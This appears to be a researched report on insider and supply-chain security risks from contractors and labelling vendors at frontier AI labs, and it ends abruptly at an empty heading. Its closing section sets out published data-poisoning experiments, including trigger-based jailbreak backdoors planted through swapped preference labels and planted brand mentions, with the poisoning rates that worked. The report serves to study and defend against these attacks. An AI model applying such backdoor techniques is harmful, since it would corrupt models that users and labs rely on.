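# Security risks from outside contractors and data-labelling vendors at frontier AI labs

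## Who the outside workers are and what they can reach

Frontier AI labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, develop the most capable general-purpose AI models and buy much of the work behind them from other firms. These firms write and grade training data, test models before release, and supply software, computing power and support staff. Some of their workers need to see things the labs would rather keep private, such as training instructions, unreleased models and sometimes people's conversations with a chatbot. The security risk is that these things leak, that someone uses them without permission, or that a worker corrupts the training data.

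Unlike most contractors, data labellers can corrupt a model's training data, because models learn partly from what labellers write and grade. They can also leak company secrets, as a payroll firm or a cleaner can.

### Five kinds of outside worker

Crowd labellers do short tasks that need no professional training. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026) describes Ernest, a former online tutor who plays recorded conversations of about a minute at a tenth of normal speed and marks, to the millisecond, where each speaker starts and stops. He suspects that the recordings help a chatbot talk more naturally, but he does not know.

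Expert contractors are professionals who are paid by the hour or the task to produce or grade training data in their own field. *OpenAI Is Paying Ex-Investment Bankers $150 an Hour to Train Its AI* (Shibu, 2025) reported that OpenAI took on more than 100 former investment bankers to build financial models that would teach its AI the routine work of junior bankers. Labs often get workers through a data-labelling vendor, a firm such as Mercor, Surge AI, Scale AI or Handshake AI that recruits and manages the people who make the data. The distinction between crowd workers and experts is not always clear. Mercor also recruits people to rate ordinary ChatGPT conversations, and one of them described the job as "very rote" in Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*, though it reportedly pays over $50 an hour. It makes sense to count these reviewers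 with the experts because they come through the same vendor.

Staffing-firm workers are on an agency's payroll but use a lab's own accounts, systems or premises. A hypothetical help-desk technician placed by an agency would log in with a lab account on a lab laptop, and might be able to reset other people's passwords. There is little public evidence about what such workers can open at any particular lab. This gap matters because their access could easily be wider than a labeller's.

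Evaluation contractors test a lab's models, often before release. In its answers to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs among its outside testers. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), outside organisations tested GPT-5's ability to carry out computer attacks, deceive, and help plan laboratory work. Some contractors run part of the test on systems the lab does not control. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* describes one example, Irregular, which runs test environments where labs' models attempt cybersecurity exercises.

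Software and cloud suppliers' programs and machines handle a lab's secrets, even though the suppliers have no need to look at them. The program Insightful records Mercor contractors' hours to the second and monitors their computer activity. It therefore has access to the grading instructions on their screens, whether or not anyone at the company that makes it ever looks. Similarly, a lab that runs a model on rented machines keeps it on hardware that somebody else operates.

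### Degrees of being inside

A labeller can work on a frontier model for months without accessing the lab's network. To work for Mercor, Katya, a writer profiled by 凤凰网, had to sign a contract, undergo a background check and install monitoring software. She then joined a Slack channel where several hundred people were writing sample questions for a chatbot and the answers it should give. Managers referred only to "the client", and she never learned whose model she was training.

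Vendors design the work to conceal the client's identity. Projects have code names, and contracts forbid workers who discover the client's identity from telling anyone, including colleagues. One Mercor agreement lets workers say only that they provide expertise in some field to help a leading lab improve its models. Some workers are so nervous about breaking these rules that they replace even the code names on public forums, using "Poe" for a project called "Raven", for example.

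This arrangement has a security benefit, because somebody who takes over Katya's account gets into the vendor environment (the computers, accounts and storage that the outside firm runs) and not into the lab's core systems. But it also puts the lab's instructions on computers that the lab does not run, and more than one firm may stand between the lab and the person reading them. For the ChatGPT reviews, Mercor organises the work through a recruiter called Crossing Hurdles, according to The Insider's *OpenAI платит людям-подрядчикам за чтение личных переписок пользователей с ChatGPT*, a Russian-language summary of the original investigation.

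Evaluators can get much closer access. In the summer of 2026, METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety nonprofits, each sent one researcher to OpenAI for a three-week exercise. The researchers could read internal code and documentation and speak with some technical staff. OpenAI escorted them on site and gave them devices that "never left the premises", according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. That autumn, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six Apollo staff would work within OpenAI for four months.

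Even these visitors have less access than employees. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms for a six-week stay by Transluce, another nonprofit. Its staff are promised access to at least one internal-only model and to raw chains of thought, the working text a model produces before it answers. OpenAI vets the staff and supplies the devices, and Transluce calls the arrangement "not comparable" to employee-level access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors in that autumn's programme can read OpenAI's internal Slack.

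"Inside the lab" can describe both a person who cannot name the lab and a researcher who reads its source code under escort. How much each can see is not enough to rank them, because escorted researchers see far more, but there are only a handful of them and they are watched.

### What there is to lose

Model weights are the numbers learned in training and used to calculate a model's outputs. Anyone who copies them and has enough computing power can run the model without the lab's permission or safeguards. Source code is the set of programs a lab uses to train, serve and monitor its models. A thief with the code but not the weights would still have to pay for the training.

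Datasets are more varied. Preference data, the oldest staple of outsourced labelling, records which of two or more answers a person judged better. Training a model on it makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. In the ChatGPT review work that OpenAI calls Project Lily, a reviewer reads part of a conversation, summarises what the user wanted, and rates several candidate answers from one to seven, according to IBTimes Australia's *Inside Project Lily*.

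Ratings of this kind teach a model to sound good, which doesn't always mean doing the task well. Programming partly avoids this problem because a computer can check whether code compiles and gives the right output. A financial analysis or an advertisement can't be checked this way, so labs pay professionals to write a rubric, a list of criteria that a person or a computer uses to grade an answer. Workers often add a "golden output", the ideal answer under that rubric, and sometimes each step of the reasoning that leads to it.

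Rubrics can also go into a reinforcement-learning environment, a simulated task with automatic scoring in which a model learns by trial and error. 凤凰网 describes how Mercor's contractors build what the company calls "worlds". A team of lawyers, consultants or bankers receives its own email accounts, calendars and chat application. It then acts out a business project, such as a mining company deciding whether to enter the data-centre business, and produces a hundred or more files. Another team uses those files to look for requests that a model working in the simulated company cannot handle, then writes new rubrics and golden outputs for them.

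A lab's rubrics would show a competitor what the lab counts as good work, and a collection of requests that defeat its model would show where the model is weak. The competitor could use both without stealing any weights. Futurism's *Companies Just Learned a Brutal Lesson About Training AI* describes this as the labs' main worry about their vendors.

Access to an unreleased model is a different kind of asset, because a person can use a model without having a copy of it. Evaluators of GPT-5 worked with early checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during development. Some experts also received what OpenAI calls helpful-only models, which answer any request, including harmful ones. An intruder with such an evaluator's login could use the model without copying its weights. The lab could end that access by cancelling the login once it noticed the intrusion, but it could not take back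 copied weights.

User conversations also matter because exposing them can harm people outside the industry. Four contract workers who worked on Meta projects through the platforms Outlier and Alignerr told Business Insider that the chats they reviewed included users' real names, phone numbers and email addresses (Fortune, 2025). Two of them saw selfies, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Contractors at Meta Could See Users' Personal Data, Including Selfies*. A Meta spokesperson said the company deliberately limits how much personal information contractors see, but that those on personalisation projects may see some under its published terms (Fortune China, 2025).

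*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), which draws on leaked documents and real prompts, reports that hundreds of contractors read ChatGPT conversations for OpenAI. They do not see usernames, and OpenAI filters out names, addresses and similar details, though it concedes that the filter misses some. Reviewers also receive a summary of the user's past use of ChatGPT, which can include a location, according to IBTimes Australia. Removing names does little to protect users if the remaining details are enough to identify them. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review, but according to The Insider, it does so only for users who have turned on a setting that allows it, and only after removing account identifiers.

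Outside workers also handle material that belongs to third parties rather than to the labs or their users. According to *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents*, Outlook Business' summary of a Wired report, OpenAI and Handshake AI asked contractors to upload real documents, spreadsheets and code from past or current jobs. The contractors had to remove the confidential parts themselves, with help from a ChatGPT-based scrubbing tool, so the protection of other employers' secrets depends on each contractor's judgement of what is confidential.

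The table shows what is known about each kind of worker's access to these assets. "Documented" means a lab or an outside firm has itself confirmed the access. "Reported" means the evidence comes from journalists, workers or leaked documents. "Unknown" means neither kind of evidence was available; it does not mean "no access".

| Asset | Crowd labeller | Expert contractor | Staffing-firm worker | Evaluation contractor | Software or cloud supplier |
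|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights (ability to copy) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Source code | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Documented: CNA | Unknown |
| Datasets and rubrics | Reported: 凤凰网 | Reported: 凤凰网 | Unknown | Documented: Transluce | Reported for monitoring software, unknown for its maker's staff: 凤凰网 |
| Unreleased models | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Documented: OpenAI | Unknown |
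| User conversations | Documented: Fortune China | Reported: Cox | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The public wording leaves open whether any of OpenAI's autumn 2026 assessors could copy model weights. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as offering the assessors "model checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data" where an evaluation needs them. A checkpoint contains weights, so this could be read as permission to hold a copy. But thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reproduces more of the terms, which in METR's case refer to "sampling" checkpoints. Sampling a model means sending it prompts and collecting its answers, which a person can do through an interface without receiving the file.

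Labs also disclose little about data labelling. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gives OpenAI a score of zero for disclosing how it acquires training data. For its o3 and o4-mini models, the company mentioned "human trainers" among its data sources but gave little more detail.

### How access becomes loss

The most ordinary way for confidential material to leak is through carelessness. Tom's Guide's *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites* reports that Surge AI left a list of approved and forbidden websites for work on Anthropic's Claude in an open Google Drive folder. Pressure at work can also cause leaks, and these are harder to notice. A retail specialist at Mercor had to write requests that would defeat a model, and the time she was allowed for each fell from eight hours to five and then to three and a half. She told 凤凰网 that, to keep up, she switched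 off Insightful and pasted her prompts into Copilot and ChatGPT to ask how to make them harder. This passed confidential project work to chatbots outside the vendor's control.

Deliberate theft requires an insider, meaning any employee or contractor who misuses legitimate access, whether by choice or under coercion. A lab can block downloads and log every file a person opens, but it has a harder time stopping someone from photographing the screen or memorizing what it shows. Labs worry that even a few hand-picked evaluators might take what they learn to a rival. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, citing unnamed people, reports that the precautions under discussion included having lab employees watch evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two labs at once.

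Even a loyal worker can be a security risk, because attackers can steal the worker's credentials, which are the passwords, keys or tokens used to get into a system. An attacker might trick a contractor into typing a password on a fake page, or might carry out a supply-chain attack by tampering with software that the contractor's firm already trusts and collecting the keys from there. Futurism reported that Mercor attributed its 2026 breach to an exploit linked to LiteLLM, an open-source software project. An attacker using stolen credentials appears to be the worker they belong to, so a background check on that worker offers no protection.

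A shared or rented account looks much like a stolen one from the outside. Somebody passes the interview and the identity check, then lets another person log in, perhaps for a cut of the pay. Mercor claims to accept only 1 to 2 per cent of applicants, and people trade advice online about how to get past its automated interview, according to Bianet. An account that has already passed is therefore worth money. Unlike the victim of a stolen account, who may notice and complain, the holder of a rented one has every reason to keep quiet.

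Outside workers could also tamper with the data they produce. Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of training data to change how the trained model behaves. A labeller could prefer the worse answer whenever some topic comes up, or write a rubric that rewards a subtle error. Tools that watch for stolen files would not detect this, because nothing leaves the vendor's system. Catching it requires checking the work itself, and reviewers already struggle to catch text written by chatbots. Vendors strictly forbid contractors to submit such text, yet their staff told 凤凰网 that filtering it out is a constant battle. The retail specialist asked one chatbot whether her prompt sounded artificial and, if it did, to make it sound more human. She did not intend to harm the model, but if reviewers have trouble spotting shortcuts like hers, they may also miss careful sabotage.

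### Why the number of readers matters

Suppose that *n* workers can all read the same confidential document, and that each has a probability *p* of leaking it in a given year, independently of the others. One worker stays silent with probability 1 − *p*. All of them stay silent with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of at least one leak is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. If *n* is 30,000 and *p* is 1 in 100,000, the chance of a leak within the year is about 26 per cent. If *p* is 1 in 10,000, meaning that 9,999 of every 10,000 workers can be expected not to leak the document, the chance is about 95 per cent.

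The values of *p* are invented, since nobody has published a measured one. A single document is also unlikely to go to everybody on a platform. Katya's channel held several hundred people, and with 300 readers the same two values of *p* give about 0.3 per cent and 3 per cent. But a headcount on any one day is too low because it misses people who have left the project and remember what they read. Vendors replace workers who fall behind, and a contractor who spoke to Bianet saw the workforce on her project triple.

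The formula also assumes that leaks are independent, which is probably false. Workers on a project share a vendor, a chat channel and often a grievance. If their leaks tend to happen together, the chance of at least one is lower than the formula gives. In the extreme case, where a single break-in exposes every account or none, the chance is just *p*, but any leak exposes the whole collection.

Even so, a lab cannot count on secrecy for a document that it shows to everyone in a large workforce. When *p* is small, the risk of a leak depends almost entirely on the product of *n* and *p*, so cutting the number of readers to a tenth lowers the risk about as much as making every reader ten times more trustworthy. The lab can decide who gets the document, although it can only guess at *p*. If *p* is 1 in 10,000, keeping the yearly risk below 5 per cent means showing the document to no more than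 about 500 people.

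## How labs came to rely on outside labour, 2017 to 2026

In 2017, training an AI system on human preferences took only a few hours of outside work. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained programs to play Atari games and control simulated robots without showing them the score. Contractors with no special training read one or two sentences about the task, then chose the better of two clips, each a second or two long. Each choice took three to five seconds on average. The experiments used between 30 minutes and five hours of human time.

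So little was enough because the researchers used the choices to train a second program, a reward predictor, which did most of the judging. It gave each clip a total score *r*. The predicted chance that a person would prefer clip 1 to clip 2 was

exp(*r*₁) / (exp(*r*₁) + exp(*r*₂))

The chance is 50 per cent if the scores are equal and about 88 per cent if clip 1 leads by 2 points. Training adjusted the scores until the predictions fitted the contractors' choices, and the game-playing program then learned to do whatever the predictor scored highly. The researchers also assumed that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time, which allows for careless contractors but not for a contractor who picks the worse clip on purpose.

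Judging text takes longer, and people agree about it less often. By 2019 OpenAI was buying labels for its language models from Scale AI. For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), the researchers sent Scale passages with four possible continuations each, and Scale's labellers chose the best continuation. The researchers gave the labellers written instructions and about 100 worked examples, but still agreed with them only 46 per cent of the time on summaries and 38 per cent on tone. Random guessing would give 25 per cent.

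OpenAI then worked more closely with its labellers. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) thanks its contractors by name, which would be unlikely today because vendors hide workers and clients from each other. For *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), a second labeller often commented on the first one's work, and the researchers talked with labellers on Slack.

The amount of work given to contractors was also growing. *WebGPT* (2021), which describes a model that searches the web to answer questions, used 10 contractors from the freelancing site Upwork and 46 from Surge AI, most of them graduates. They wrote about 6,200 demonstrations at roughly 15 minutes each and made about 21,500 comparisons at roughly 10 minutes each. The total was some 5,100 hours, about a thousand times as many as in the longest 2017 experiment. Five of the 56 people produced about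 half the data, so one dishonest contractor could have greatly influenced the dataset.

### InstructGPT and Sama

OpenAI's InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, made human feedback central to training a general-purpose model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes hiring about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI. The contractors wrote example answers for a training set of about 13,000 prompts. For another set of about 33,000 prompts, they ranked four to nine model answers per prompt, which produced 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons rather than one.

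Labellers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The judgement of a few dozen people had done more to make the model follow instructions than a hundredfold increase in size, which gave labs a strong reason to buy more such judgement.

OpenAI screened the contractors for judgement. Candidates had to flag sensitive text and rank answers much as the researchers did, with a rough pass mark of 75 per cent agreement. They also had to write careful answers to delicate requests and say which groups' sensitivities they felt able to recognise. None of the four criteria concerned confidentiality, although about four-fifths of the prompts in the ranking set came from OpenAI's customers. OpenAI did filter personal information out of the training prompts. It also hired a second group from the same vendors, without screening, to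 see whether they liked the model's answers too. The unscreened labellers agreed with one another 77 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for the screened group, so the test did not noticeably improve consistency.

At about the same time, OpenAI was paying much less for another kind of labelling. Perrigo (2023), in TIME's *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour to Make ChatGPT Less Toxic*, reported that from November 2021 the company sent tens of thousands of text passages to Sama, an outsourcing firm with staff in Kenya. Many of the passages described sexual abuse, violence or self-harm. About three dozen workers labelled them so that OpenAI could train a filter to detect such material. OpenAI confirmed that Sama's workers had contributed to the filter. The contracts set a rate of $12.50 an hour, of which workers took home about $1.32 to $2. Sama said the rate also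 covered its other costs. Sama ended the work in February 2022, eight months early, after a separate project to collect images for OpenAI had gone wrong.

Sama's workers sorted disturbing text into categories, which takes care and stamina but no professional training. A lab can save money by sending such work to wherever wages are low, but it can't do this with tax returns or medical diagnoses, which require trained professionals.

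### Why better models needed harder questions

As models improved, they learned less from easy tasks. Training by trial and error compares a model's attempts at a task and shifts the model towards those with higher grades. If the model passes every time, all its attempts get the same grade, so there is no better attempt to shift towards. For a pass-or-fail task with pass rate *q*, the variance of the grades is *q*(1 − *q*), which is 0.25 when the model passes half the time and about 0.01 when it passes 99 per cent of the time. The variance is also zero if the model never passes. This is one reason to use a rubric with many criteria, since a failed attempt can still earn part marks.

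Labs therefore started paying for tasks just beyond their models' abilities. Workers call a request that a model can't handle a "stumper", and finding one is surprisingly difficult. According to 凤凰网, a model might solve an advanced physics problem and then tell a traveller to change between two train lines that never meet. Even experts misjudge which problems a model will fail to solve. The Swedish business site Dagens PS describes Bogdan Grechuk, a mathematician at the University of Leicester who trains models for Surge AI. He writes problems that he is convinced no model will solve for two years, then sees the latest ChatGPT answer them in half an hour.

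Because these problems go stale so quickly, labs keep needing experts to replace them, even when each expert does the job well. The demand has also spread well beyond doctors and programmers. 凤凰网 lists advertisements for chefs, archivists, private detectives, police sergeants and rental-counter clerks, and one for an expert in the humour of North American teenagers.

Many professionals are willing to do this work because their own fields are hiring less. In August 2025 Handshake, the careers site behind the vendor Handshake AI, had over 16 per cent fewer job postings than a year earlier and 26 per cent more applications per posting. Some recruits had already lost work to AI. A television writer named Chris told the Chinese news site 凤凰网 that his former employer had started drafting episodes with ChatGPT, and that training models was now his only income.

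### Revenue and headcount

Mercor had gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70 per cent more than in the whole of 2025, according to The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*, which draws on the company's financial documents. About 91 per cent came from companies that make general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are among its top customers, so one vendor handles work for three direct competitors.

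Mercor's gross revenue includes the money it passes on to its workers. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, a Chinese summary by 茄子 (2026) of a report in The Information, says workers receive about two-thirds of gross revenue. That would be about $410 million in six months. NDTV's *At 23, Two Indian-Origin Billionaires Double Wealth, Now Worth $4.2 Billion Each* reported that by November 2026 Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, was claiming sales of $250 million in the latest month, or $3 billion a year if every month matched it. He published the figure while announcing a funding round, and nobody outside the company has confirmed it.

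Other vendors publish less. Surge AI has passed $1 billion in revenue without venture capital and has hundreds of thousands of gig workers, according to Dagens PS, which cites Fast Company. Reuters put Scale AI's 2024 revenue at about $870 million, before Meta bought 49 per cent of the company.

Headcounts are harder to compare because vendors count different things. Mercor counts about 30,000 professionals working each week, according to *You Could Be Next*, a report by The Verge and New York Magazine that 凤凰网 translated and beSpacific's *Laid-off lawyers, history PhDs, scientists now part of a miserable gig economy* excerpted. Foody told Fast Company that Mercor's network had over 100,000 experts, while TrustList's *Mercor raises $750 million at a $20 billion valuation* reports that the company claims more than five million. The five million figure probably includes everyone who has ever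 signed up. Scale AI's claim of more than 700,000 graduates is also not a weekly count of people working.

The number of active contractors matters most for security, and how thinly the work is spread among them can be roughly estimated from revenue. Mercor gives its average pay as $111 an hour. At that rate, $410 million buys about 3.7 million hours in half a year, or 142,000 hours a week. That is less than five hours a week for each of 30,000 people, or full-time work for about 3,500. If the true average were only $50 an hour, it would be about ten hours each, or full-time work for 7,900. Mercor therefore uses roughly four to eight times as many people as it would need if they all worked full time. Spreading the work this widely weakens security if those people see the same material.

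### What labs gain by outsourcing

The strongest reason for using outsiders is that a lab might need a tax lawyer for a week and an archivist for an afternoon, and a smaller permanent staff couldn't cover as many professions. Experts are also scarce. Foody says that labs want three to four times as many as Mercor can supply, although he benefits if people believe this. Advertised pay also suggests scarcity, at $110 to $250 an hour for doctors and $60 to $150 for lawyers. The San Francisco Standard's *San Francisco’s youngest billionaires are betting on a new kind of job* (2025) describes many of Mercor's workers as people with doctorates, law degrees or Wall Street careers.

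Labs want specialists for their rare expertise and can recruit them directly, as OpenAI did with a group of former investment bankers, but a vendor can find them faster. Kim (2026), in *Mercor*, a profile for the investment firm Contrary, argues that traditional recruiters take months to find specialists, while the older labelling platforms have plenty of workers but too little expertise. Katya, the writer whom 凤凰网 profiled, received one Mercor offer on a Sunday evening, with an onboarding call scheduled for 45 minutes after she was due to sign. Mercor already knew her from an earlier project, but a process that fast leaves little time to consider whether someone should see a particular client's material.

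Vendors can also shrink a workforce quickly. Katya's first project stopped two days after she joined, and a supervisor cancelled it a few days later. Bianet interviewed a consultant for the Russian technology company Yandex whose team of 30 learned by email that a two-year project was over. This flexibility is valuable to a lab because it rarely knows what data it will need once the next model is trained. But each cancelled project leaves people who know about the lab's work and may feel badly treated.

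Cost explains less of labs' reliance on outside labour than it did in Sama's day. Mercor puts the industry average for AI trainers at $31 an hour, and simple tasks at $12 to $25, though workers recruited to label data in Swedish reported earning about €3 an hour, according to Dagens PS. Expert work is expensive, and the vendor's share adds to the price. If contractors receive two-thirds of what labs pay, an hour of work costs the lab 1.5 times the contractor's wage. Ignoring benefits and office costs, it would be cheaper to hire a salaried expert at the same hourly wage if the lab could keep them busy for more than two-thirds of their paid hours. A lab could probably find that much work for a programmer, but would struggle to find it for a police sergeant.

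Outsourcing also keeps workers off the lab's payroll and spares the lab many of an employer's obligations. Bianet reports that Scale AI agreed in April 2026 to pay $12.5 million to settle claims, including that it misclassified workers as contractors and did not pay them for time spent waiting for tasks. Surge AI faces similar allegations in court. These cases concern vendors, and there is no direct evidence that labs outsource to avoid employment law. But outsourcing does mean that workers who challenge their status sue the vendor first.

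### Tutors, AI judges and automatic scoring

xAI tried putting the work on its own payroll. It built up a large team of annotators, whom it calls AI tutors, to train its chatbot Grok. Business Insider reported in September 2025 that xAI had laid off about 500 of them, roughly a third of the team, and xAI announced that it would increase its specialist tutors tenfold. The company had run into the same shift from generalists to experts as everybody else, and had to handle the layoffs itself. It had also been a customer of Scale AI, so hiring tutors had not ended its use of vendors. In-house tutors do have one clear security advantage, which is that the lab controls their accounts and computers. But moving the work in-house doesn't by itself reduce the number of people who read a document.

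AI-generated feedback replaces some of the people who read and rate model outputs. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), researchers asked versions of Google's model PaLM 2 which of two summaries was better. The largest version matched human preferences 78 per cent of the time and the smallest 63 per cent. InstructGPT's screened labellers had agreed with one another 73 per cent of the time, though on different tasks, so the largest model agreed with people about as often as people agreed with one another. In *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences*, Thomas and Craswell (2023) found that a model could label search results as accurately as hired labellers. However, small changes in the wording of its instructions affected its accuracy unpredictably, so the researchers still needed high-quality human labels to check it against.

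Both experiments used models that are now several generations old, and current ones should be better judges. This weakens the case for paying people for simple ratings. Better models help less with stumpers, because a model that can't solve a problem may not recognise a good solution either. Vendors also warn that models trained on AI-generated data can get worse, though they have an interest in saying so.

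People still have to build environments with automatic scoring, even though a program does the grading. One Mercor contractor told 凤凰网 about spending 16 hours a day, for several days, producing files for one of Mercor's simulated businesses. Once an environment is finished, a model can attempt its tasks many thousands of times without anyone reading the output, but the people who built it have seen what the lab wants the model to learn.

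Mercor seems to expect this kind of work to grow. In July 2026 it bought Deeptune, a start-up that designs reinforcement-learning environments, though it says fields such as law will still need human experts. It already relies on AI for much of its own work. PYMNTS's *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform* (2026) reports that the company spends three times as much on running AI models as on employees' salaries.

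Automation seems to have changed what labs buy from outsiders without reducing how much they spend. Mercor's gross margin, the part of revenue left after direct costs such as contractors' pay, rose from about 27 per cent in 2025 to 33 per cent in the second quarter of 2026. The company predicts 56 per cent by 2030, according to 茄子. If direct costs are nearly all contractors' pay, contractors' share of revenue would fall from about two-thirds to 44 per cent. Mercor's revenue was running at $2 billion a year in June 2026. At the lower share, it would pay contractors as much in total as it did then once revenue passed about $3 billion a year, a rate Foody claims Mercor has already reached. The same money could, however, go to fewer people on higher pay.

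Labs that buy environments also depend on suppliers in a new way. A preference label is data that the lab can compare with other people's answers to the same question, whereas an environment is software, often with its own scoring program, that the lab runs as part of training. A mistake or deliberate change in the scorer would affect every attempt the model makes in that environment.

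## What a dishonest labeller could do to a model: experiments from 2023 to 2026

A dishonest labeller can change a model only by handing in false work and hoping that training turns it into the behaviour they want. Since 2023, researchers have tested how well this works, mostly by corrupting public datasets themselves and training small open models on the result. A labeller who only chooses between two answers can do less damage than one who also writes the questions, answers or tasks.

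### How a false label reaches the model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback still works much as it did in the 2017 Atari experiments. Labellers' choices train a reward predictor, now usually called a reward model, and the chatbot then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

A false label does its damage while the reward model is learning. For each comparison, training tries to make this quantity small:

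−log σ(*r*(chosen) − *r*(rejected))

Here *r* is again the score, and σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*x*)). Applying σ to the gap between two scores gives the same probability as the 2017 formula. If a labeller marks the worse answer as better, training moves the two scores in the wrong direction. One wrong label has little effect if honest people have labelled many similar comparisons. Suppose 95 per cent of labels favour the safe answer and 5 per cent the harmful one. The gap that best fits these labels is ln(0.95 / 0.05), or about 2.9 points in favour of the safe answer, so the reward model still ranks the two correctly.

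A saboteur therefore does better where no honest labels contradict the false ones. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as an unusual word. If only the saboteur's prompts contain the trigger, every comparison that includes it has a false label, even if those comparisons are a tiny part of the dataset. The reward model can then learn to prefer harmful answers when the trigger is present and safe ones otherwise. Ordinary tests won't show this, because the testers don't know the trigger.

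Some labs and researchers use direct preference optimization, which leaves out the reward model. Training raises the chatbot's probability of writing the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, so a false label changes the chatbot directly.

### False labels and a secret trigger

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, simulated a labeller who wants a chatbot to obey harmful requests whenever a secret word appears. They used a public Anthropic dataset in which labellers had marked the less harmful of two answers. In part of the dataset, they added the word to the prompts and swapped the labels. They then trained reward models and chatbots based on the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Meta's LLaMA-2.

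The reward model was easy to corrupt. The smaller version normally scored the safer answer higher in about 73 per cent of test comparisons. After the researchers corrupted 0.5 per cent of the data, or 212 comparisons, this fell to 42.5 per cent when the trigger was present. With 5 per cent corrupted, it fell to 28 per cent. Without the trigger, accuracy stayed at about 74 per cent, so a lab that checked only ordinary test scores would not have noticed the corruption.

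Getting the backdoor into the chatbot was much harder and took about 5 per cent of the data, or roughly 2,100 comparisons. The labeller can't control what the chatbot writes during the last stage of training, and if the chatbot rarely gives harmful answers, the corrupted reward model has few to reward. A narrower attack, limited to prompts about murder, worked with 3 per cent. A general attack also worked with 3 per cent when the chatbot had a second round of training on the same prompts, though the backdoor was weaker than the one from 5 per cent.

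The set-up also helped the attacker, because the same person wrote each prompt and judged the answers, nobody checked for hostile labels, and the researchers reused the prompts in both stages of training. Even so, Rando and Tramèr thought that 5 per cent might be impractical in practice. Whether it is depends on how evenly the work is shared. If 300 people do equal amounts, 5 per cent is the output of 15 of them. But one saboteur could be enough on a project like WebGPT, where each of the five busiest contractors produced roughly 10 per cent of the data.

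### Planting answers

Many contractors also write answers, which gives them more ways to tamper with the data. In *Best-of-Venom* (2024), Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues tried to make a chatbot praise or criticise a chosen company or group, such as Coca Cola, Pfizer or refugees, without using a trigger. They added comparisons in which the preferred answer mentioned the target in the desired tone, and used a language model to write these answers so that they closely resembled the originals. The planted comparisons made up 1 per cent of one preference dataset and 4.6 per cent of another.

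The models came from Google's FLAN-T5 family, with 3 billion parameters for the reward model and 11 billion for the chatbot. On average, the corrupted reward models preferred a planted answer to a good original one 80 to 95 per cent of the time, depending on the dataset and tone. The chatbot then wrote 32 answers to each prompt, and the researchers trained it on the highest-scoring one. They repeated this three times and counted an attack as successful if the share of answers containing planted mentions kept rising and reached at least 10 per cent. Of 24 attempts, 18 succeeded.

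Praise was easier to plant than criticism. In ten of the twelve attempts at praise, the chatbot ended up mentioning the target in at least 95 per cent of its answers. That is too often for a covert advertisement, since people would quickly notice a chatbot that mentioned the same brand in nearly every answer.

In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) compared 22 open models with up to 32 billion parameters, trained with direct preference optimization. In one test, they altered 3 per cent of the training data so that a trigger would make the model mention a company, a politician or immigration. The average rise in mentions ranged from less than one percentage point to 82 points across models. Vulnerability increased with model size in the Qwen-2.5 family but decreased with size in the Yi-1.5 family. It is therefore difficult to predict from these results how a particular frontier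 model would react.

The choice of trigger mattered almost as much. In Llama-3-8B, an ordinary question used as the trigger raised mentions of Tesla by about 6 points, while an out-of-place word raised them by 97. This helps defenders somewhat, because the triggers that worked best also tend to be the ones a reviewer would find odd.

Fu and colleagues also varied the amount of corrupted data from 0.01 to 5 per cent. For the same model, brand and ordinary question, they fitted the formula

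log *f* = 143.37*r* − 7.41

where *f* is the share of answers that mention the brand and *r* is the share of corrupted data. Each extra percentage point of corruption multiplies the mentions by about four. The researchers conclude that even a minimal amount of poison can substantially change a model, but this formula suggests otherwise for small amounts. It starts at about 6 mentions in 10,000 answers, and corrupting 0.1 per cent of the data raises that by only 15 per cent.

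A second test swapped labels to make the model worse on one quality when the trigger appeared. With 5 per cent of the data corrupted, helpfulness fell by 21 to 58 points on an automatic scale, while honesty fell by less than 12. The researchers also trained models to misbehave when the prompt gave the year as 2024 or 2025. The models also misbehaved when the year was 2026 or 2027, which had never appeared in the training data. A lab that tested only the original triggers would underestimate the problem.

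### Does a bigger dataset help?

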